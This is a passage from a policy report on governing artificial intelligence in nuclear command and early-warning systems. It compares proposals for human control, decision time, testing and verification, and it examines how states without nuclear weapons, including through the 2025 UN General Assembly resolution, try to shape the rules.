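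Even for conventional weapons, governments disagree about how much control people should have. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets. Britain says the right degree of involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances, while the United States prefers to talk about machines carrying out the intentions of commanders. Russia objects to any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement".

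*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* defends the phrases "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment", even though they lack exact definitions, because they direct attention to what people actually do. It also argues for keeping people involved on moral grounds, because a decision about nuclear weapons may call for compassion and mercy, which computers are unlikely to have in the foreseeable future. On this view, a leader has to do more than check that the software has interpreted the sensor data correctly.

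Some officials from non-nuclear states object to the principle of human control over nuclear use. According to Su and colleagues, they have argued in closed meetings that requiring it might imply that nuclear use is acceptable as long as a human orders it. Their objections helped get the principle removed from the US-led declaration on military AI in 2023. Drafters could address this concern by adding that nothing in the standard makes any use of nuclear weapons lawful.

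For nuclear-relevant decisions, a practical definition would probably need to include an independent source of information, time to consult it, and the authority to reject the software's output. A president who has three minutes to decide and sees only what one program has selected has that authority, but no independent source and no time to consult one.

### Three sets of proposals

The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024) contains the most detailed proposals. The network, a London think tank, examined AI alongside five other technologies, including cyber weapons and deepfakes, and proposed about forty "guardrails" against the risks. Each comes with questions for governments to ask themselves, such as whether they have a way to measure when staff rely too heavily on software. Only six guardrails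 are public pledges, and the rest are assessments, training and best practices. The rule against delegating launch authority to machines is among the best practices, although one pledge covers human control in general.

Bianco and Paul, who wrote the accompanying report, designed the framework so that each government could adopt it immediately and on its own. They intended the guardrails for discussion with France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the questions for governments less willing to accept limits. The framework's weakness is that each government assesses itself. Bianco and Paul hope that states without nuclear weapons will put the same questions to nuclear-armed states.

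SIPRI's proposals depend more on agreement between states. In March 2025, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan recommended two tiers in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions. They would then tell one another which nuclear systems worry them most if combined with AI, and agree on technical red lines for those systems. National rules would cover related military systems, such as missile defence and satellite surveillance. The red lines would be set system by system because AI develops too quickly for a single technical ceiling to last, and a limit that suits early warning may not suit a submarine. In October, Su and colleagues added nearer-term steps, including a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, crisis hotlines for incidents involving AI, and national declarations.

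The most ambitious proposal is the Rome Declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). It came from a meeting of more than 200 people in July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that they included Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories included the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege, according to The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). The declaration calls for a treaty to prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, but it does not define "reckless", so a government could join the treaty and maintain that its own integration was careful. Nikita Gryazin of the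 European Leadership Network, quoted by Clarke, calls the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value will depend on what follows.

| | European Leadership Network | Su and colleagues at SIPRI | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main form | Measures each state adopts alone | A shared principle, then limits for particular systems | A treaty, with further steps by states and AI developers |
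| Launch | No delegation to machines | Human control in all nuclear-armed states; no autonomous nuclear weapons | No automated system makes the final decision |
| AI in warning | Only if reliable, transparent and trustworthy | States identify the riskiest uses and agree red lines | No "reckless integration" |
| Time to decide | No specific guardrail | Reliance on AI for launch on warning could be a subject for talks | Longer decision time; a move away from launch on warning |
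| Nuclear arsenals | Deterrence stays intact | Focus on reducing risk | Elimination within an agreed period |

The proposals differ most over nuclear deterrence. Bianco and Paul want to reduce risk without undermining deterrence, whereas the Rome signatories reject the idea that security can rest indefinitely on mutual destruction. In March 2025, Su and colleagues expected nuclear-armed states to accept, for the time being, only measures that prevent inadvertent use and leave their strategies unchanged. A government that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection could therefore adopt most of the guardrails now, but endorsing the whole Rome Declaration would mean questioning its own defence policy.

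### Eight candidate provisions

The simplest duty is never to let a machine order or carry out a nuclear launch by itself. The European Leadership Network adds that people must oversee target identification, so that no autonomous system selects targets. Su and colleagues would also ban autonomous nuclear weapons, including any vehicle that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, because a government could otherwise evade the ban by calling the vehicle conventional. They believe no state operates such a weapon yet, so most governments would give up little, though Russia would presumably have to change or abandon its Poseidon programme.

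This ban would need to be explicitly permanent and cover every kind of automation. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves open the possibility of doing so later. A ban on AI alone would permit an automatic launch system that followed fixed rules, such as a version of Perimeter without the officers.

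Limits on AI in warning and assessment are harder to draft. The European Leadership Network proposes a public pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command unless it is "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy", but gives no threshold for any of the three. A more exact rule would let software search sensor data and flag possible launches, but only a person could assign the official confidence level, and the software could not remove a report from that person's view. Even this division would be hard to maintain, because sensors and radars already filter out an enormous amount of noise before anyone sees the data.

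A duty of independent confirmation would build on dual phenomenology. Staff could not report high confidence until two types of sensor had detected the attack. The same AI model could not process both feeds, because a faulty model can make both wrong. Bianco and Paul suggest that several AIs could check one another's sources and reasoning, but this would help only if the models made different mistakes. The main drawback of the duty is delay, since a government that accepted it would have to wait for ground radars to confirm a satellite warning before treating it as certain.

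The European Leadership Network wants governments to define each military use of AI explicitly, test the system for that use and keep it within those bounds throughout its life. It also wants backup systems that run in parallel, and procedures for staff to take over manually. Su and colleagues say that even in classified settings, regulators could model their rules on the European Union's AI Act, which imposes heavier duties on riskier civilian systems. Kimball would require military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and would have independent auditors check their practices.

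Punishing people for errors could discourage them from reporting those errors. One of the network's pledges would hold individuals responsible for errors caused by overreliance on technology. An officer who trusted a false alarm for a few minutes would then have a reason to keep quiet about it. Civil aviation deals with this problem by limiting penalties for crews who report honest mistakes, and a nuclear standard would probably need a similar rule.

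Protected decision time would oblige a government to give its leaders a minimum period to think. France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised something close to this in a 2022 working paper. As Su and colleagues noted in March 2025, it called for procedures that allow leaders "sufficient time to gather information", but it did not specify a number of minutes. A modest version of the duty would set aside for deliberation any time that AI saves. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly goes further and wants states to give up prompt retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* notes that removing vulnerable silo-based missiles would also reduce the danger of a false alarm, but takes no position on whether the United States should remove them.

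Kimball proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would prevent conventional military AI systems from taking actions that could lead to nuclear use. A standard might require targeting software to stop and refer any target on a list of nuclear-related sites to a senior commander. But the list would always be incomplete, because a government would hardly give an enemy the locations of its secret command posts.

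Such a barrier would also bind states without nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Russia has used those bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine could reasonably refuse a rule that protected the bombers. The European Leadership Network proposes a narrower pledge not to attack an adversary's nuclear command systems, which would protect the radars but not necessarily the bombers.

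To publish its doctrine, each nuclear-armed state would have to declare which nuclear functions AI may and may not perform, and who must approve each step. Su and colleagues suggest that the UN Security Council could endorse such declarations. Secrecy need not rule this out, and other governments could point to a state's declaration when questioning practices that appeared to differ from it.

Finally, rivals could agree to notify each other of incidents, for example when a false alarm has caused one of them to move its forces. Su and colleagues recommend dedicated hotlines, which they think could particularly benefit India and Pakistan. They cite as precedents the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and a 2013 American–Russian link for cyber incidents. They also propose rules of conduct for AI-enabled forces, modelled on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American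 and Soviet ships. Because notification works only if the recipient believes the message, the European Leadership Network wants governments to digitally sign official communications, which would help a leader distinguish a real video message from a deepfake.

### Three provisions applied to one warning tool

A hypothetical system shows how much these provisions differ in practice. Suppose an allied headquarters receives data from radars in six countries and from the satellites of a nuclear-armed ally. An AI tool gives each possible missile a score from 0 to 100, ranks them by score and moves any below 20 to a second screen. A duty officer reads the list and decides what to report to the ally.

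| Provision | Permits | Forbids | Leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation of launch | The tool exactly as described | Connecting the score to a system that can launch nuclear weapons | Whether a high score may automatically raise the alert level of bombers |
| Independent confirmation | Using the score to decide which tracks to check first | Reporting high confidence when both feeds have reached the officer only through the tool | Whether two feeds are independent if the same supplier's software cleaned both earlier |
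| Testing and failure reporting | Using the tool for types of missile covered in its tests | Using an updated version without new tests, or concealing a missed launch | What counts as a pass, and whether anyone outside the alliance learns of failures |

The ban on delegation hardly affects the tool. Requiring independent confirmation would change its design, because the officer would need a direct view of at least one sensor or a telephone line to the radar site. American officers used such contacts to establish that the November 1979 alarm was false. None of the three provisions clearly deals with the second screen. An officer who never looks at it has in effect let the software decide which warnings to ignore, even though he approves every report that leaves the building. Only a limit on AI in assessment, such as a ban on hiding reports, would solve this.

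The testing provision also needs a realistic pass mark. Suppose engineers simulate 300 attacks and the tool misses none. A tool that missed 1% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the engineers could claim with 95% confidence only that the tool misses no more than about one attack in a hundred. To claim one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 simulated attacks without a miss. Both figures assume that real attacks would resemble the simulations. False alarms are easier to test, because engineers can replay years of real recordings from days without an attack. A standard could reasonably set a strict limit on false alarms and require governments to disclose how little they know about the rate of missed attacks.

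### Verification

Su and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that AI does not necessarily change a weapon's physical signature, and it would be even harder to determine how much AI had influenced a decision or at what stage. They considered the access inspectors would need "practically impossible", even between cooperating states.

Reading the code would not show whether a state was complying, because even experts cannot fully explain how a machine-learning model reaches its answers, and the owner could replace the model the day after an inspection. A government would also have a sound military reason to refuse access, since an adversary could use it to search for false signals that fool the model. Finding a commercial model on a military computer would prove little about how it is used, because armed forces can adapt such models to many purposes. For example, according to Su and colleagues, the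 Chinese military turned a publicly available language model from Meta into a tool for intelligence analysis.

Nuclear arms inspections have had to protect military secrets before. Under New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, developed an "information barrier" with Britain, a device intended to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. Comparable checks might be possible for AI.

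| Check | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading published rules on who approves what | The official division of authority | Whether staff follow the rules in a crisis |
| Watching an exercise that includes a planted false alarm | Whether a crew can catch the error | Whether the same procedures apply in wartime |
| Examining a launch console | That a person must turn a key | What information that person has received |
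| Comparing a model's digital fingerprint with an earlier one | Whether the file has changed since testing | What the model does, or whether another one is in use elsewhere |
| Running a secret model on agreed cases and releasing only "pass" or "fail" | Performance on those cases | Performance on different ones |

A digital fingerprint is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Even a tiny change to the file changes the string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. A government could deposit the fingerprint of a tested model with another state and later show that the model had not changed. Fingerprints and sealed tests have no public precedent in nuclear command, and neither would reveal a second, undeclared system. They would be more useful between allies, whose officers already work in the same headquarters and can see which software the staff use. Su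 and colleagues suggest that close partners such as Australia, Britain and the United States could agree on evaluation methods first and offer them to the nuclear-armed states later.

The value of an unverifiable commitment depends on what a state would gain by breaking it. A government has little to gain from secretly letting a machine launch its nuclear weapons, because it would be among the first victims of an error. The same is largely true of secretly skipping testing or independent confirmation, because these protect the state that practises them. But a state that secretly kept an improved ability to track enemy submarines while its rival gave it up might gain a decisive advantage, so a promise without verification would be worth much less.

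The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of relying on promises. It banned a whole class of weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a very large secret programme. The convention still gave other governments a clear rule to cite when the programme came to light. If a government kept a commitment on AI in good faith, its officers could also cite it when they refused an unsafe system, and its procurement officials could write it into contracts. But Saltini and Pan warn that without benchmarks, promises of human control offer little more than an illusion of safety. A vague pledge may even do harm if it persuades leaders that they have dealt with the problem.

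### The case for self-imposed limits

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that states are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements on AI that threatens their nuclear forces, and should concentrate on managing the risks of their own systems. It suggests starting with uses where the stakes are low, people have time to review the output, and engineers can measure success and isolate failures. Predictive maintenance meets most of these conditions, but judging whether an attack is under way meets almost none. It also suggests AI could strengthen human control, for example by helping to prevent unauthorised access to nuclear weapons.

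A government can adopt self-imposed limits immediately and fit them to its own forces, which matters because Britain's submarines do not face the same time pressure as American silos. It can enforce detailed rules without showing them to a rival, and it can be stricter than any text that all nine nuclear-armed states would accept. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts within days. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate. The drawback was that neither side had a right to inspect the other's cuts, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its share.

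This argument is convincing for false alarms, untested software and overreliance on machines, since a government can reduce all of these by itself. It is much weaker for dangers that come from the other side. If the United States tests its own warning systems, China's are no safer, and limits on Chinese surveillance do not protect China's mobile launchers from being tracked by others. Non-nuclear allies also have no say in a self-imposed rule and get no warning before a new government drops it. Self-imposed limits and agreements can still support each other. If several governments adopted and published similar testing rules, they would have a common text to negotiate from, and a state that had already accepted the restrictions at home would have less reason to oppose them abroad.

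## What leverage do states without nuclear weapons have?

States without nuclear weapons cannot force a nuclear-armed state to change its command system, but they can influence what it promises in public and set conditions on the systems they share with it. Their earlier campaigns did best when they controlled part of what they wanted to limit and the great powers had little to lose. Both conditions hold only partly for AI in nuclear command systems (NC3). The governments pressing for rules also disagree about whether to make nuclear weapons safer or abolish them.

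### The case that they can shape the rules

A nuclear war would kill people in countries that had no part in starting it. Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that soot from a war between India and Pakistan could damage harvests so badly that more than two billion people would starve. The figure depends on how much smoke reaches the upper atmosphere, which scientists dispute. Nuclear testing has also harmed some countries. Kazakhstan reminded the UN General Assembly in September 2025 of the more than 450 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, a Soviet site on its territory, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025). These harms give states without nuclear weapons a strong claim to be heard, but don't enable them to force anyone to listen.

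Votes give states without nuclear weapons something closer to real leverage. These states make up 184 of the UN's 193 members, so they can pass a General Assembly resolution without the support of any nuclear-armed state. Such resolutions aren't binding, but nuclear-armed governments seem to care about the legal ideas that develop from them. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts, Pakistan and Israel told the First Committee in October 2025 that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) did not bind them and did not contribute to customary international law. Customary law develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and a state that objects consistently while a rule is forming can claim an exemption. A government that expected the treaty to have no influence would have less reason to record such an objection.

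Some non-nuclear states also have leverage because a nuclear-armed ally needs their help. Canada, Denmark and Australia host or help to staff parts of the American warning network, and could attach conditions to that support. Others gain influence by hosting talks, as the Netherlands and South Korea have done on military AI, because the host usually writes the first draft.

Control over technology looks like the strongest source of leverage, but it would be hard to use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI processors need. But the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023 largely because the United States pressed them to. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the United States some control over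 where they are sold. A Dutch government that withheld the machines over nuclear policy would hurt one of its largest companies and mostly disrupt the production of civilian chips.

Soliman (2025), in *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion*, argues that many governments in the Global South would notice dangers that the great powers overlook, because they have lived through proxy wars and security arrangements that outsiders imposed. He also expects middle powers to act as a bridge, because they have advanced technology and work with several great powers at once. His list of middle powers includes India, which has nuclear weapons, and Turkey, whose drone maker Baykar has signed export agreements with 35 countries. A government with an export industry like that has a commercial reason to resist strict rules on military AI, so a technically advanced state will not necessarily advocate restraint.

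### The case that they cannot

Nuclear-armed states can stay away. All nine boycotted the first conference to review the TPNW, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*, 2026). North Korea told the First Committee in 2025 that its nuclear status was irreversible and that no resolution should put it up for discussion. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that the United States called UN efforts to shape the future of AI "a gross violation of national sovereignty".

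Russia gave a more developed reason. Its delegate said that discussions of AI in nuclear command should take place primarily among states that have nuclear weapons, because the subject is extremely sensitive, and should not be separated from wider talks on strategic stability. This is partly reasonable, since only those states can change these systems and only they know what they would give up by accepting a given limit. Australia, which supported the UN resolution that Russia opposed, also said that nuclear-weapon States were "ultimately responsible for managing these risks". But Russia's approach would give other countries that would suffer from a mistake no say in how to prevent it.

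Outsiders also cannot see the systems. A government that doesn't know where a rival or an ally uses software in its warning network may ask for the wrong safeguard, and will have trouble telling whether it got what it asked for. Allied officers in shared headquarters see more, but secrecy rules prevent them from discussing what they see publicly.

Umbrella states face a further problem, because they depend on the country they would be criticising. In 1985 New Zealand refused to admit an American destroyer because the United States would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The next year the United States suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand. A country that borders Russia or North Korea would find it much harder to do without that commitment. Reliance on foreign AI adds to the problem. Gupta quotes Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who estimate that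 the United States and China employ 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers and control 90% of its computing power.

### Four precedents

The Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone is the clearest success. In April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, the presidents of Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of the region. The Mexican diplomat Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature in Mexico City in 1967. Its members may not make, acquire or host nuclear weapons. In a separate protocol, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them.

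All five eventually ratified that protocol, Britain first in 1969 and the Soviet Union last in 1979. Several attached conditions. The United States reserved the right to reconsider if a member attacked with the help of a nuclear-armed state. The treaty suited Washington, which did not need nuclear bases in Latin America and wanted to keep Soviet missiles out. It also took a long time to cover the whole region. Argentina and Brazil, which both had ambitious nuclear programmes, were not fully bound until 1994, and Cuba did not ratify until 2002.

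The campaign against anti-personnel landmines went ahead without several great powers. Consensus-based UN talks had produced only weak limits by May 1996. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to negotiate a complete ban and return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 to sign it. Austria wrote the early drafts, while a network of charities and activists, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, collected evidence of injuries and lobbied governments at home. The final negotiations in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, failed to get it and withdrew.

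In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined, but members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped. Under President Obama, the United States adopted most of the treaty's rules for its forces outside Korea, though later presidents changed that policy several times.

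Bjertén and Varella report that by late 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had begun to withdraw from the ban, citing Russia's war and their own defence needs. They also report that Ukraine had declared its obligations suspended, which the treaty does not allow. All six countries border Russia, which never accepted the ban. A rule that great powers reject can therefore change behaviour for decades and still lose members when one of those powers threatens them.

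Supporters of the TPNW copied much of the landmine campaign. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014. In 2016 Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa sponsored the General Assembly resolution that started the negotiations, and the United States urged its NATO allies to vote against it. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend, under pressure from its parliament. In July 2017 it cast the only vote against the final text, and 122 states voted in favour.

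The treaty bans nuclear weapons completely for its members, but no country has given up a nuclear weapon because of it. Global spending on nuclear arsenals rose by 19% in 2025 to $118.8 billion, according to figures from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) cited in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). Membership seems to have stalled, since the conference in December 2026 counted 75 parties, the same number Cuba's delegate gave in October 2025.

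Melissa Parke of ICAN told reporters that the conference had nonetheless influenced nuclear-armed states. Around the time it met, Britain opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France expanded compensation for people its tests had harmed. The timing is weak evidence of influence at best, because victims in both countries had been campaigning for decades. Both measures also deal with past tests and don't change current nuclear policy. However, interest in the treaty extends beyond its members, as 26 states that had signed but not ratified it also attended the conference, along with 46 observers.

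The Stockholm Initiative took the opposite approach and asked nuclear-weapon states for steps they might accept. Sweden started it in 2019 with fifteen other non-nuclear states, seven of which relied on American protection: Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea and Spain. In February 2020 the group proposed 22 "stepping stones", including extending New START, which the United States and Russia did a year later. In January 2022 the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

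The initiative probably deserves little credit for either step. New START survived mainly because a new American president wanted it, and the 2022 declaration repeated words that Reagan and Gorbachev had used in 1985. Russia invaded Ukraine the month after the declaration, and New START expired in 2026. Sweden and Finland, two of the initiative's original members, have since joined NATO. The group had better access to nuclear-armed governments than the TPNW's supporters did, but those governments lost nothing by ignoring its proposals.

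The following table compares the conditions in these four cases with those for AI in NC3.

| | Did the advocates control what they wanted to limit? | Did the great powers have little to lose? | Could a great power block the text? | Could others check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Yes, their own territory | Mostly | No | Yes, through international inspections |
| Landmine ban | Partly: their own mines | No | No | Partly, through reports and monitoring by campaigners |
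| TPNW | No | No | No | For current members, through existing nuclear inspections |
| Stockholm Initiative | No | It depended on the step | In practice yes, because only they could carry it out | For some arms limits |
| AI in NC3 | Only in systems they share or supply | For a ban on launch by machine, but not for limits on warning or tracking | Not in the General Assembly, but yes at NPT conferences | Hardly at all |

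The landmine ban achieved so much without the great powers because many of its members had mines to destroy. A treaty on AI in NC3 that only non-nuclear states joined would have a much smaller effect, since they have no nuclear forces to regulate. With shared equipment, however, an umbrella state can decide how its own radar software works or how its officers may use an alliance's targeting tool, much as the Latin American states made rules for their own territory.

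Campaigners against landmines could also introduce ministers to people who had lost a leg to a mine. Advocates of an AI standard have to argue from older accidents and from experiments, because no public evidence links AI to a nuclear false alarm. Procedure is another obstacle, since a single party could block the final text at the 2026 NPT review conference. The conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

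In one respect, advocates start from a better position than they did with the TPNW. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have already promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and India has said humans would make that decision. Advocates can ask these governments to specify what human control requires in warning and planning, which is a much smaller request than disarmament.

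### The states pressing for rules

Mexico, Austria and Kazakhstan want to abolish nuclear weapons and regard rules on AI as an interim measure. They, El Salvador, Kiribati and Malta were the first six sponsors of the 2025 draft resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to the UN's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico told the First Committee that total elimination was the only guarantee against nuclear risk and that the draft should be read with complete disarmament in mind.

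Mexico does not oppose the technology itself. At a forum in New York in November 2026, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto accepted that AI might help officials understand a situation and identify threats more accurately. According to Karim, Fausto worries that AI's speed could leave leaders less time to think and to calm a crisis. They would also have to interpret complicated software's behaviour and another country's intentions at the same time.

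Austria came to the subject partly through its work on autonomous weapons, on which it wants a binding treaty. Its foreign minister at the time, Alexander Schallenberg, told a conference in Vienna in April 2024 that people must continue to decide who lives and who dies. Austria was also one of the main architects of the TPNW. Kazakhstan has authority because it gave up the warheads it inherited from the Soviet Union. In its 2025 speech it called nuclear weapons "the greatest threat to humanity" and expressed concern about AI in nuclear weapon systems. It also stressed nuclear-armed states' promises not to attack members of nuclear-weapon-free zones. Those promises matter to Kazakhstan because it lies between Russia and China.

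The Netherlands and South Korea focus on military AI in general. They started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and sponsor a UN resolution on military AI. Both are umbrella states, and according to most public accounts, the United States has long stored nuclear bombs in the Netherlands. They want military AI to be used responsibly but do not challenge nuclear deterrence. Soliman recounts that 61 countries endorsed a document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, under which military AI must comply with national and international law. Despite their moderate approach, the United States, an ally of both, voted for their UN resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025.

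Among umbrella states, Australia has the easiest position on nuclear AI to identify, because it explained its vote in detail. It called the 2025 resolution an important "demand signal" for human control and for openness about nuclear doctrine. It also wanted the text to mention opportunities for AI to reduce nuclear risk, and it encouraged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear-weapon States.

Japan has submitted its own resolution on a world without nuclear weapons every year since 1994. It presents the resolution as a realistic path that both nuclear and non-nuclear states can follow, and speaks as the only country to have suffered atomic bombing in war. The approach has critics on both sides. China voted against the 2025 text as unbalanced, while Egypt abstained partly because it thought some passages weakened the nuclear-weapon States' duty to disarm. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the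 bombing of Hiroshima, criticised Japan for not attending the TPNW conference in 2026.

Canada has been more active on AI in general than on its nuclear uses. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called in autumn 2026 for like-minded countries to form coalitions to build and govern AI, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Canada can draw on its experience of the landmine campaign, but as a member of NORAD it has more to lose from a dispute with Washington.

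Brazil later co-sponsored Mexico's draft, but its work on disarmament is more technical. With Norway, it proposed a UN group of scientists to study how to verify nuclear disarmament, with a first meeting in 2027. Russia said it would not take part and would disregard the group's findings in any future negotiation. South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the NPT, presided over the 2026 TPNW conference. Brazil and South Africa both want nuclear-armed states to disarm, and neither is protected by an ally's nuclear weapons.

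### The 2026 calls to act together

In June 2026, Gupta urged middle powers to negotiate as a bloc instead of asking the great powers for access to technology on whatever terms those powers offered. Three months later, Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) with the leaders of eighteen other countries and the European Commission. The statement asks companies to test frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

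The statement says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but does not mention nuclear weapons or armed forces. The United States, China and Britain did not sign at the launch, and the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement does not define the thresholds or create a mandatory testing regime. The statement could still be useful for nuclear systems, because a body that tested frontier models might find faults in a model that armed forces also use, though the body would have no access to the military version.

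Twelve of the twenty signatories rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, while Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa belong to the TPNW, so governments that disagree about nuclear deterrence were able to agree on a text. But Mexico, Austria, Brazil, Japan and South Korea were not among the first signatories. Few of the countries that have done most on nuclear AI also lead on frontier AI.

Chatham House thinks Britain should help to coordinate the group. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to lead work towards a global agreement on AI. Having Britain lead could bring a nuclear-armed state into the discussion. But Britain voted against the 2025 resolution, so its leadership might also keep nuclear command off the agenda.

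### Abolition or risk reduction?

Some supporters of abolition worry that any rule for nuclear AI would make nuclear weapons more acceptable. Officials raised the same concern about the 2023 declaration on military AI. One version of the objection is that a rule on who may order a nuclear strike implies that some strikes are permissible, while for a member of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), the order is illegal whoever gives it.

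Another version of this worry is that a nuclear-armed government could present its promise on AI as progress and use it to put off disarmament, which the NPT obliges its parties to negotiate in good faith. There is some evidence for this, as France, the United Kingdom and the United States pointed to their existing pledge on human control when they voted against the 2025 resolution. A safer arsenal may also be easier to defend to voters, and therefore easier to keep.

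Supporters of risk reduction answer that forbidding one dangerous practice does not approve the rest. The Geneva Conventions regulate how armies treat prisoners without making it lawful to start a war. Abolition would take many years even if the nuclear-armed states wanted it, and a false alarm could kill people in the meantime, including in the states that raise the objection. Careful drafting can also help address the objection, as in the Seoul summit document, which called for human control over nuclear decisions "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

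The parties to the TPNW have largely accepted this answer. Their declaration of December 2026 warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning could increase the risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. It also said that immediately ending reliance on nuclear weapons "is imperative". These 75 states have the strongest reasons to fear legitimising nuclear weapons, and they concluded that they could demand both human control and an end to that reliance. Careful wording answers the objection about meaning, but it cannot stop a government from using a modest promise as an excuse. Abolitionists would therefore do better to press for provisions that require real changes, such as longer decision times, than to settle for another statement that people make the final choice.

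Governments that rely on deterrence have the opposite concern. Pakistan told the First Committee that a purely humanitarian and ethical debate trivialises the security needs of states that depend on nuclear weapons to deter attack. India said that until a global disarmament agreement exists, the morality of nuclear weapons must be judged alongside each state's responsibility to protect itself. An umbrella state could make a similar argument, and might refuse a standard that described its defence policy as illegitimate. But Australia supported Mexico's resolution the day after Mexico had told the committee that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons would remove the risk, which suggests that references to disarmament need not lead umbrella states to refuse.

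## What did the UN General Assembly demand in 2025, and what followed?

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not those systems use AI. The resolution, 80/23, is not legally binding and passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it, and the other three had abstained in committee a month earlier. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for autumn 2026, but no public record can be found of a new draft or a vote at that session.

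### Mexico's draft

Mexico began the process in July 2025 and presented its draft on 30 October to the First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does. UN Transcripts records Mexico's delegate as saying that the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had raised the same concern in the preceding days. He also said the consultations were a kind of constructive dialogue generally missing from the committee. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, listed AI among the session's concerns, alongside threats to resume nuclear testing and withdrawals from disarmament treaties.

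Sixteen countries sponsored the draft. According to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), ten countries joined Mexico and its five original partners before the vote: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. Nine of the sixteen are from Latin America and the Caribbean, the region that banned nuclear weapons from its territory in 1967. No NATO member sponsored it, nor did Australia, Japan or South Korea.

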